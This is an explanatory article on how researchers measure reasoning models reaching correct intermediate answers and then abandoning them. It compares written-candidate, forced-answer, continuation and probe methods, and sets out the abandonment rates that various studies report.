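# Correct Answers That Reasoning Models Reach and Then Abandon

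## What counts as reaching an answer and then abandoning it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The working is called the reasoning trace. It can run to thousands of words, and special markers separate it from the final answer. Developers train models to reason this way through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026), the reward combines the correctness of the final response with adherence to the output format. Some smaller models instead learn to reason this way by training on traces that a larger model wrote.

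A reward of that kind does not grade intermediate answers, and a trace often contains several. The model arrives at a value, writes "Wait" or "Alternatively", and works the problem again. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 426 statements of an answer in 100 traces sampled from mathematics problems, about four per trace. The later statements usually repeat the earlier ones, but not always. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model counting bricks in a picture. Partway through, it reached the correct count, six. It then wrote, falsely, that two bricks were missing on the right-hand side, and finished with five.

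It is not obvious how anyone could know that the model "had" six, because a trace has only one official answer, at the end. For any earlier point, researchers have to attribute an answer to the model, and they commonly do so in four ways. Three of these involve editing the trace or looking inside the network, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

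An invented trace shows how far the methods can differ. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are multiples of 3 or of 5 but not of both, and the right answer is 24. The model writes five sentences and then answers 28:

1. There are 20 multiples of 3 and 12 multiples of 5, so 32.
2. Wait, 15, 30, 45 and 60 are in both groups.
3. Taking those four out leaves 16 in one group and 8 in the other.
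4. Alternatively, I can count the shared numbers once, which is 20 + 12 − 4.
5. So the answer is 28.

Did this model reach 24 and abandon it?

### Written candidates

The most literal method counts only answers that the model wrote down. Kang and colleagues split each trace at its line breaks and had a second language model mark every step that stated a value for the requested quantity. The second model only had to recognise an answer, not solve the problem. A rule-based checker then compared each value with the reference answer, which sorted each pair of successive values into one of five types: right then right, wrong then right, right then wrong, wrong then the same wrong value, and wrong then a different wrong value. Checking can be stricter for puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used simulators to test each intermediate solution in a trace and identify the move at which it failed.

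On the invented trace this method finds 32 and 28. Both are wrong, so the model abandoned nothing.

Looking for answers in the text of a trace misses any that the model has worked out but not yet written. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a second model read unfinished traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B and name the answer as soon as the text revealed one. On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, other methods could recover the eventual answer well before this reader could. The method can also find false answers, since it may mistake a value the model is only trying out for a conclusion. Human judges accepted 94% of the 426 candidates in Kang and colleagues' sample, but in a trace that ends wrong, one misread candidate is enough to make it look as if the model abandoned a correct answer.

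### Forced answers

A researcher can cut the reasoning trace short and prompt the model for an answer, rather than wait for it to state one. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the model finish its trace, then cut it after each sentence in turn. At each cut, they appended the marker that ends the reasoning and then the opening of an answer, worded so that the model's next output had to be the answer itself. Ballon and colleagues cut the trace at each tenth and, because their questions were multiple-choice, measured the probability of each answer letter. Caldarella and colleagues added a sentence in the model's own voice: "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem."

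Suppose we cut the invented trace before the first sentence and then after each one, make the model answer immediately at each cut, and get 30, 32, 28, 24, 28 and 28. After the third sentence, the trace contains 16 and 8, and the model adds them to get 24, the right answer. By this method, the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. But 24 appears nowhere in the trace, and the model may never have given it unprompted.

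Cutting the trace and adding words puts the model in a situation it would not have produced itself, which has several known side effects. The most obvious concern is that the choice of words affects the answer, though this effect appears modest. Caldarella and colleagues compared two stopping phrases on VL-Rethinker, a model that reasons about images, and found that questions became solvable in much the same order with both. Ballon and colleagues got similar curves from the Qwen3 models with a different phrase. Both checks concern whole sets of questions, so the wording could still change the answer for a single trace.

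Formatting was a bigger problem. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B wrote a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer, and the model leaned towards the letter A when that command was in its context. Ballon and colleagues found that its accuracy was lower with the full trace than with the first 90%. Some of those questions would count as correct answers lost at the end of the trace, although it was the formatting that had changed.

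A forced answer may also be a copy of an answer already written in the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took correct worked solutions and changed only the closing sentence, to state a wrong answer. Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer 98% of the time and Phi-3-mini 47%. Neither is a reasoning model, and neither was cut off in the middle of its own trace, but the result suggests that a forced answer taken just after a written candidate adds little information beyond the candidate. Kang and colleagues found a compatible result in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. When they ended a trace at a written candidate, the model gave a different answer in under 0.5% of cases. They had selected traces that ended with the right answer and repeated it more than six times, so the figure is weak evidence about traces that go wrong.

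Cutting the reasoning very early causes a different problem. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that several models then continue reasoning in the space meant for the answer, so the result no longer reflects the answer they had reached at the cut. GPT-OSS-20B did not do this, which *OS-Pruner* attributes to better training in following instructions.

### Continuation answers

A forced answer can also underestimate the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that a solution may depend on a step the model takes reliably but late. Answers forced before that step will be poor, even though the model is on course to solve the problem. They instead cut the trace and let the model continue reasoning. Using a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten hard mathematics problems, they generated 100 continuations at each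 sentence and recorded how many ended in the right answer.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, use a version that takes less compute. They cut the trace at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", generate one continuation from each cut, and collect the answers. They tried this with the model always choosing its most probable next word, and also with some randomness in the choice. In one example, the original trace ended at 50, but the most common answer among the continuations was 96, which was correct.

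The two kinds of reading can give very different results on the same text. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces from which one model had answered wrongly and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the second model saw the first fifth of each trace. It was right in 21–34% of cases when forced to answer immediately and in 43–68% when allowed to continue reasoning first, depending on the pair of models.

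That difference is also the weakness of the method. A continuation answer includes whatever the model worked out after the cut, so a correct one shows that the model could reach the answer from that point, not that it had already done so. When continuations are sampled randomly, their answers can also vary. Suppose ten continuations from the third sentence of the invented trace give 28 seven times and the correct answer, 24, three times. A researcher who takes the most common answer would find no loss, while one who accepts any correct continuation would conclude that the model abandoned a correct answer.

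### Probes

The remaining method does not need an answer. It uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided traces into chunks at words like "wait" and "double-check", merged neighbouring chunks so that each held one written answer, and had another model label that answer right or wrong. They then trained a very small network to estimate the probability that the answer was right, using the activations from the reasoning model's last layer at the last token of each chunk.

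Probes differ in what they are trained to predict. Zhang and colleagues' probe estimates correctness. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* predicts which option the model will finally choose, and Datta and colleagues' probe predicts whether the current answer will be the final one. The last two do not directly measure correctness. They are also difficult to use as evidence of abandonment. If a probe trained to predict the final choice predicts B halfway through a trace that ends in D, the model may have changed course, or the probe may be wrong.

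A negative result may mean only that the probe was too weak. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes on a single token's activations did little better than chance, while a probe that weighed all the activations up to that point succeeded. A positive result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is more informative than accuracy here because most of a strong model's intermediate answers are right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have high accuracy but an AUC of only 0.5.

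AUC measures only how well a probe ranks right answers above wrong ones. A probe that scored every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51 would have an AUC of 1, but its scores would be useless as probabilities because they would not be calibrated. When a probe is calibrated, four in five of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions by score and averages the gap between each group's score and the share of its answers that were right. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on one set of competition problems and tested it on a harder set, with an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe still ranked answers tolerably (AUC 0.76), but its scores were off by 28 percentage points on average.

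Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on points inside a chunk to predict whether the next written answer would be right. After the third sentence of the invented trace, the next written answer is 28, which is wrong. A perfect probe would therefore give that point a low score, even though the forced answer there is correct.

So the model abandoned a correct answer if we judge by the forced answers, but not if we judge by the written candidates or this probe. If we judge by the continuations, the result depends on how we count them. A claim that a model abandoned a correct answer is therefore incomplete without the method used to determine it.

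### From single traces to rates

Whatever the method, the answers it returns along one trace form an answer trajectory, A0, A1, … An, where A0 is the answer with no reasoning and An is the answer after the full trace. Most studies build this trajectory from forced answers. When the answer at any earlier point is compared with An, each question has one of four outcomes: it stays right, stays wrong, is gained (wrong, then right) or is lost (right, then wrong).

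The questions that are right at the earlier point are those that stay right plus those that are lost. The questions right at the end are those that stay right plus those gained. Subtracting one from the other gives an identity:

final accuracy = accuracy at the earlier point + gained − lost

If a model first answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, then corrects 30 wrong answers and abandons 8 correct ones, it ends with 40 + 30 − 8 = 62 correct answers.

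| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong at first | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Accuracy figures alone show a rise of 22 points. A model that gained 22 points and lost none would show the same rise, so we can't tell from an average improvement how many correct answers were lost.

If the earlier point is A0, the lost questions give the endpoint loss rate, here 8%. Ballon and colleagues report this quantity, which leaves out everything between the two ends. The invented trace starts at 30 and ends at 28, so it counts as "stays wrong", although the forced answer was right after the third sentence. The abandonment rate includes such cases. It is the share of all questions on which at least one cut of the trace yields the right answer but the full trace does not. Caldarella and colleagues define it formally and call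 it harmful overthinking. *ThinkBrake* (2025) calls such traces recoverable.

Suppose 12 of the 30 questions that were wrong both at first and at the end were right at some point in between. The abandonment count is then 8 + 12 = 20 of the 100 questions, a rate of 20%, compared with an endpoint loss rate of 8%. The abandonment rate can never be lower than the endpoint loss rate if both are calculated from the same readings. It also depends on the denominator, since those 20 questions are a fifth of all questions but more than half of the 38 failures.

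When the earlier point is A0, only the endpoint loss rate belongs in the identity. Adding the abandonment rate to final accuracy instead gives the accuracy of oracle stopping, which halts each trace at its first right answer and so requires knowing that answer beforehand. In the example, that is 62 + 20 = 82. For Qwen3 on GPQA, Caldarella and colleagues report a final accuracy of 55.8% and an abandonment rate of 22.1%, which add up to the oracle accuracy of 77.9%. The same model scored 37.0% with no reasoning. The 18.8-point rise from that score to final accuracy equals gained minus lost, but the 22.1% abandonment rate cannot be used as the value of "lost".

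The measured abandonment rate also depends on how often a study samples the model's answer. An extra cut in the trace can add a correct intermediate answer but never remove one, so a study that forces an answer after every sentence will tend to find more abandonment than one that does so after every tenth. Many of the additional correct answers are brief. Datta and colleagues therefore smooth their trajectories, accepting a new answer only once it has held for a set number of consecutive sentences. For Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, this reduced the average number of answer changes per trace from 3.59 to 0.61. In the invented trace, requiring an answer to hold for two consecutive sentences would remove the 24, so the trace would no longer count as abandonment. Smoothing discards correct answers that come from guessing or wavering, but it would also discard a sound answer that the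 model replaced one sentence later.

Reading the traces by hand is slower but separates some of these cases. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 competition problems that R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, got right when allowed less text and wrong when allowed more. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and dropped it. In one, for example, it reached 220, suspected that it had overcounted, and settled on 198. The study attributed 16 of the other cases to the model exploring a different path and 10 to artifacts of degraded output.

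## How often do models end wrong after having been right?

The first researchers to study long reasoning traces were looking for wasted computation rather than abandoned correct answers. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the term "overthinking" for when a model spends far more computation on a problem than it needs. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3, it produced 13 solutions in a row, all arriving at 5.

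Researchers tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from elementary word problems to competition questions. They had another language model divide each response into solutions, each with an explicit answer. Most responses contained two to four solutions. When a response contained a correct answer anywhere, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time.

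The study did not measure how often models abandon a right answer, so the 92% figure is not evidence that they rarely do. Its efficiency score is the share of a response's tokens that come before the first right answer, and a response receives this score if any of its solutions is right. A response that reached the right answer, 5, and then changed to 6 would score the same as an equally long one that reached 5 at the same point and kept it. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, both models scored slightly above 50%, so roughly half of their text came after the first right answer. Later studies examined what happens to the answer after that point.

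### Written answers

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and extracted the candidate answers written in them. The problems came from five mathematics sets. More than half of each model's traces (1,920) came from 60 problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, because each model attempted each of those problems 32 times.

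Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. For every model, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2%. Right-to-wrong changes must therefore account for less than 10% of reflections, and probably much less, since that 10% also includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

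This is a share of reflections, though, not of questions. Suppose 1% of reflections turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a typical trace has five candidates and so four reflections. Up to 4% of traces would then contain such a change, although some would return to the right answer before the end. The share also depends on the mix of problems. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidates per trace on MATH500 but 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024. An easy problem on which the model confirms the same right answer six times adds six harmless reflections to the total, which makes reversals look rarer.

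Averaged over the five sets, final accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than first-candidate accuracy, depending on the model. By the identity in the previous section, that rise equals the answers gained minus the answers lost, so it doesn't show how many were lost. When accuracy falls, however, the losses must be at least as large as the fall. Accuracy fell in three of the 40 combinations of model and problem set. The largest fall was for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which went from 92.8% to 90.7% on the AMC, an easier competition than the AIME. At least about seven of its 332 traces (2%) must have started with a right candidate and ended wrong.

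*ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of a model's reasoning to locate failures in long traces, uses a stricter standard, counting only complete correct solutions rather than stated values. Between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained one. This is a share of failures only, so it is not directly comparable with the much smaller figures from Kang and colleagues. For a model that gets 30% of questions wrong, it would come to between 5% and 10% of all questions. Most traces in which a model made a further attempt after a complete solution still ended right, so continuing is not usually harmful.

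### The answer before and after reasoning

Measuring the endpoint loss rate requires only two readings per trace. Ballon and colleagues measured it for five open-weight models: three Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and the two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion). They ran each model three times on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions with four options each, and on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions from 14 subject areas with up to ten options each.

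On GPQA Diamond, the models lost 7–11% of all questions, or about 14 to 22 of the 198. On MMLU-Pro they lost 4–5%.

The models gained far more correct answers than they lost. On GPQA Diamond, their accuracy ranged from 30.8% to 42.3% without reasoning and from 49.0% to 73.1% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 40.4% to 50.4% without reasoning and from 61.1% to 79.4% with the full trace. The smallest rise for any model on either set was 18.1 points. The rise equals the answers gained minus the answers lost, so a model that lost 11% of questions must have gained at least 29%. Even in that worst case, reasoning corrected more than two and a half wrong answers for each right one it lost.

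The losses look more serious as a share of the answers that were right at the start. At most 42.3% of GPQA Diamond questions had a correct early answer, so a loss of 7% of all questions is about a sixth of those, and the share must be higher for some models. However, many of these early answers may have been guesses, since choosing at random among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time. The typesetting problem in Qwen3-8B also inflates that model's losses, because it lowers accuracy at the reading used to decide whether an answer was lost.

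### Any right answer along the way

Caldarella and colleagues made each model answer after every line of its reasoning trace. On GPQA, Qwen3's traces averaged 125.5 lines, so the model had on average more than a hundred chances per question to be right before the end. Traces from InternS1, another open-weight model, averaged 177.1 lines. On AIME 2025, the averages were 372.5 lines for Qwen3 and 514.2 for InternS1.

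| Model and questions | No reasoning | Full trace | Abandonment rate | Oracle stopping | Abandoned share of wrong endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% | 50% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% | 57% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 80% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% | 55% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. For half of the GPQA questions that Qwen3 got wrong, at least one forced answer in the trace was correct.

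As the previous section explained, oracle accuracy is final accuracy plus the abandonment rate, so the advantage of oracle stopping is the same number as the abandonment rate. Caldarella and colleagues present this advantage as a sign of how valuable it would be to stop at the right time, but it is not separate evidence for the abandonment rate. If some of the correct forced answers were lucky guesses, that luck also inflates oracle accuracy.

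The AIME percentages need particular caution because they appear to come from an unusual and perhaps very small sample. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so with one trace per problem, Qwen3's accuracy of 58.3% would mean 17.5 correct answers. All four of Qwen3's percentages are whole twelfths (3, 7, 4 and 11 out of 12), and all four of InternS1's are whole eighteenths (2, 7, 6 and 13 out of 18). These would fit samples of 12 and 18 traces, but also larger multiples such as 60 and 90, which would be two and three traces per problem. If Qwen3's sample was 12, its abandonment rate of 33.3% represents four traces, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 61%.

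Under the same protocol, abandonment rates varied widely on questions about images, where the sets average about 1,000 questions and small samples are less of a concern. Across five models, the rate was 3.9–7.8% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Rates were highest on harder sets such as MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Oracle stopping would have raised R1-VL's score on MathVision by 23.3 points, so its abandonment rate there was also 23.3%. Models ended wrong on 24% of the free-form questions they had solved at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones. One would expect the opposite if most of the right answers were lucky picks from a short list.

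### A much lower rate on mathematics

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) report the lowest figures, in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They tested six reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on MATH-500. Every 512 tokens, they forced the model to answer on a side branch, which left the original trace undisturbed. They counted a trace as a loss if a forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens was right and the final answer was wrong.

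The rate was 1.9% for Qwen3.5-2B, 2.2% for both Phi-4-mini-reasoning and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers generated eight new traces on each of 367 problems, and 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%) ended wrong after having been right. The rate for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model was also 3.4%.

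Zhou and colleagues then measured the risk of continuing more directly. In each of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, they picked the first point at which a forced answer was right, again within 2,048 tokens, without looking at how the trace ended. This gave 379 points, and they let the model reason on four times from each. Because the forced answer was right at every point, accuracy started at 100%. Continuing lowered it by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations ended right.

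A similar risk can be calculated from Caldarella and colleagues' figures. Qwen3 had a right forced answer at some point on 77.9% of GPQA questions. It lost that answer on 22.1% of all questions, or 28% of those where it had reached one. That is nearly eight times the risk that Zhou and colleagues measured.

The losses behind the 3.4% average were also spread unevenly across problems. Ten of the 367 problems produced 40% of the losses, and on five problems the model lost a right answer in at least five of its eight traces. If every problem had carried the same risk, none should have come close to that. The risk is therefore almost zero for a typical problem in this set but very high for a few. The same model would have a much higher rate on a benchmark with more of these high-risk problems.

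### Easy and hard puzzles

Difficulty should affect the rate, because a model can only abandon an answer it has reached. *The Illusion of Thinking* offers the clearest view of this because its puzzles come in adjustable sizes. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers collected 25 attempts at each size of four such puzzles and located the right and wrong solutions in the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

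On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and found correct ones mostly late in the trace. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solutions. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, the share of correct solutions tended to fall or fluctuate over the trace. It rose slightly with five to seven disks and stayed near zero with eight or more.

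The pattern on easy puzzles resembles abandonment, but the study plotted solutions by their position in the trace and did not report how often a correct one was followed by a wrong final answer. Final accuracy suggests this was rare on the smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, so very few of the wrong solutions in its traces became final answers.

Abandonment should then be most common on problems of medium difficulty, because the model nearly always ends right on the easiest problems and has no correct answer to abandon on the hardest. The image results partly fit this. The rate was lowest on AI2D, where all five models ended with accuracy above 80%, and higher on the harder sets. However, Zhou and colleagues found hardly any effect of difficulty. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model got only 48.8% of OlympiadBench problems right, but its loss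 rate there was 3.8%.

### Accuracy that falls with longer reasoning

*The Illusion of Thinking* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 because OpenAI's o-series models did not expose their traces. When traces are hidden, an outsider can still run a model at several effort settings and check whether accuracy drops at the highest one, but a drop would be only indirect evidence of abandonment. The model writes a new trace at each setting, so even if its answer to the same question goes from right to wrong, the two answers come from different traces. The high-effort trace may have gone wrong from the start or run out of space without ever containing the right answer.

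Comparing short traces with long ones at a single setting has a different weakness. Ballon and colleagues found that shorter traces were more often right for all five models and on both sets of questions, but this is probably because models write more when a question is hard for them.

Zhou and colleagues show how far this can mislead. Take four traces that are still running, three of which currently hold a right answer. Two of the three finish. Of the two traces left, one is right and one is wrong, so accuracy among running traces has dropped from 75% to 50% although no answer has changed. To separate this effect from real changes, they split the change in accuracy between two token counts, T and a later T′, into two parts:

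change in accuracy = change within the traces that reach T′ + change caused by other traces finishing

For the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but the removal of finished traces, which were mostly right, lowered accuracy by 16.8. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, with a gain of 20.0 from the traces that kept running and a loss of 24.4 from the removal of finished ones. The first effect raised accuracy and the second lowered it in all six models.

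This may also affect a result from Caldarella and colleagues. They report that after a model first reaches a right answer, the probability that it is still right drops quickly and levels off at around 0.2 after about 100 more lines. Most of their image traces were far shorter than that. If the curve averages over the traces still running at each point, its far end reflects a small group of unusually long and probably difficult ones.

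Counting visible changes of course is also a poor way to measure how often models abandon right answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for places where a model shifts its reasoning partway through a trace. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this happened in about 7.6% of samples. Traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for those without one. A model may well change course because its first approach was failing, so the low accuracy does not mean that the shift replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

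*EngTrace* (2025) provides more direct evidence on a more recent frontier model. This benchmark of engineering problems checks a model's derivation against the intermediate quantities, or milestones, in a reference solution. Only 20% of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers had a milestone missing, compared with 63–78% for other models. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore tends to fail near the end, with most of the work correct. But milestones are only steps towards the answer, so a model can reach all of them and then get the last calculation wrong without ever having had the right answer.

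### Why the rates differ so much

The figures differ partly because they use different denominators. *ARBOR* reports a share of failing traces, while Kang and colleagues report a share of reflections. Zhou and colleagues' 3.8% loss rate on OlympiadBench is 7.4% as a share of failures, which is still well below the sixth to a third in *ARBOR* and further below the 50–80% in Caldarella and colleagues' language-only results.

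How many times each study checks the model's answer explains more of the difference between the studies' results. Ballon and colleagues compare two answers per trace, Zhou and colleagues look for a right answer at up to four early points, and Caldarella and colleagues look after every line. Studies that check more often catch more brief changes of answer. Datta and colleagues found about three of these per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

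Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of spacing between readings on 240 traces. They found five losses with a reading every 1,024 tokens, five with one every 512 and seven with one every 256, so the rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.9%. Readings after every line are even closer together, and these results don't show how many more losses they would have found.

A forced answer can also differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning. At 90 of the points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into its reasoning that falsely corrected that answer to a wrong one. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time. When the model continued reasoning, it ended right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the insertion. Evidently, a forced answer can depend on the last few words more than on the rest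 of the trace. The experiment did not test whether a passing remark can also produce a right forced answer, but if it can, some right forced answers in failing traces do not reflect a position that the model later gave up.

Zhou and colleagues may in turn have missed some losses. They ignored right answers that first appeared after 2,048 tokens, and in most runs they stopped the trace at 4,096. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3.3%, compared with 2.5% when they cut the same traces at 4,096. This suggests the short limit hides some losses, but not enough to explain a rate of 20%.

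The questions and models differ as well. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, while MATH-500 and OlympiadBench require a worked-out answer. Even the two GPQA results may cover different questions, since Ballon and colleagues used the Diamond subset and Caldarella and colleagues refer only to GPQA. None of these studies applied both a line-by-line protocol and a coarse one to the same traces, so they don't directly show how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the questions and models. For small models on competition mathematics, a loss rate of 2–4% is the best-supported estimate, because Zhou and colleagues replicated it across six models, with new samples and with several definitions of the final answer. The figure of about 20% on GPQA is better read as the share of questions on which a right answer appeared at least briefly but was gone by the end.

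| Study | Models and questions | Reading method | Definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models, 7–685 billion parameters; mathematics | Written candidates | Right candidate followed by a wrong one, as a share of reflections | Below 10% |
| *ARBOR* | Long reasoning traces | Complete written solutions | Right solution somewhere in the trace, as a share of failing traces | A sixth to a third |
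| Ballon and colleagues | Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion); multiple choice | Forced answers before and after reasoning | Right with no reasoning, wrong after the full trace (endpoint loss rate) | 7–11% on GPQA Diamond, 4–5% on MMLU-Pro |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3 and InternS1; science and mathematics | Forced answers after every line | Right at any point, wrong at the end (abandonment rate) | 20.3–22.1% on GPQA; 33.3% on AIME 2025, perhaps from as few as 12 and 18 traces |
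| Caldarella and colleagues | Five models that reason about images | Forced answers after every line | Abandonment rate | 3.9–7.8% on AI2D; 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six models, 1.5–8 billion parameters; mathematics | Forced answers every 512 tokens | Right within the first 2,048 tokens, wrong at the end | 1.9–3.4% on MATH-500, 3.8% on OlympiadBench |
| Zhou and colleagues | Distilled Qwen model, 1.5 billion parameters; MATH-500 | Four continuations from the first right forced answer | Share of continuations that end wrong | 3.6% |

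## Can a model's activations show whether an intermediate answer is right?

A model that replaces a right answer with a wrong one may have been unable to tell them apart, or it may have had information that favoured the right answer and not used it. The text of a trace rarely shows which happened, so researchers look for that information in the activations. In the best-known attempt, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to estimate whether an intermediate answer is right.

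### How the probe works

Zhang and colleagues tested six open-weight reasoning models: QwQ-32B and five Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. They used questions from three mathematics sets (MATH, AIME and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems) and from KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. For each model and question set, they trained a separate probe on traces from up to 1,000 questions. They split each trace into chunks, starting a new one at each paragraph that contained one of seven expressions, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "to confirm". Gemini 2.0 Flash then labelled each chunk's answer right or wrong by comparing it with the correct answer.

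If e stands for the last-layer activations at the end of a chunk and p for the probability that the chunk's answer is right, the network computes

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

The probe takes several weighted sums of the activations, and the ReLU function sets any negative ones to zero. The probe then combines the results into a single number, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so the researchers made the probe's errors on wrong answers count more in training. Often the best probe needed only one weighted sum, which means the information is easy to extract.

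However, the labels come from outside the model. Training finds whatever pattern in the activations correlates with the label "right", and that pattern may not be the model's own assessment of its answer.

### Accuracy and transfer

Zhang and colleagues report AUCs above 0.7 for all their probes on new questions from the dataset each was trained on, but their transfer results include an AUC of 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic. Probes did better on mathematics than on logic, and better on larger models. The AUC for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME exceeded 0.9, but that test set has only 30 questions.

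The probabilities were mostly well calibrated too. The expected calibration error was below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set and never above 0.14. Four of the six larger errors were on AIME.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues also tested each probe on the other question sets. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
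|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH and less well to AIME. On the KnowLogic logic puzzles, the mathematics probes did little better than guessing, though even the probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67. That probe ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its probabilities were off by 17 to 31 percentage points.

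Some of the calibration error probably comes from a change in how often the model is right. On AIME, 35% of this model's intermediate answers were right, compared with 77% on MATH. A probe fitted to MATH will tend to overestimate the chance that an AIME answer is right, even if it ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues used probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict whether its next written answer would be right. On MATH, the probes were about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 74% near the end. Accuracy peaked at 79%, and AUC also rose over the chunk.

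Those accuracies are hard to interpret, because calling every answer right would score about 77%. The probe was also not optimised for accuracy, since its training weighted errors. The rise in AUC is better evidence that the activations contain information about the coming answer.

The probe may be using only the previous answer. Models rarely change their answer from one written candidate to the next, so a probe could predict whether the next one will be right without any information about the reasoning in between.

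### Does this depend on training to reason?

To test whether the signal comes from training on long traces, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model without that training. This probe did much worse on MATH than the probe for the distilled Llama model, even when both predicted only final answers. The researchers suggest that training on long traces strengthens a model's ability to check its own work.

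But the two probes had different amounts of training data. The ordinary model gave one answer per question, so its probe had at most 1,000 examples, while the reasoning model's traces supplied 6,259 chunks. The two models also wrote different text.

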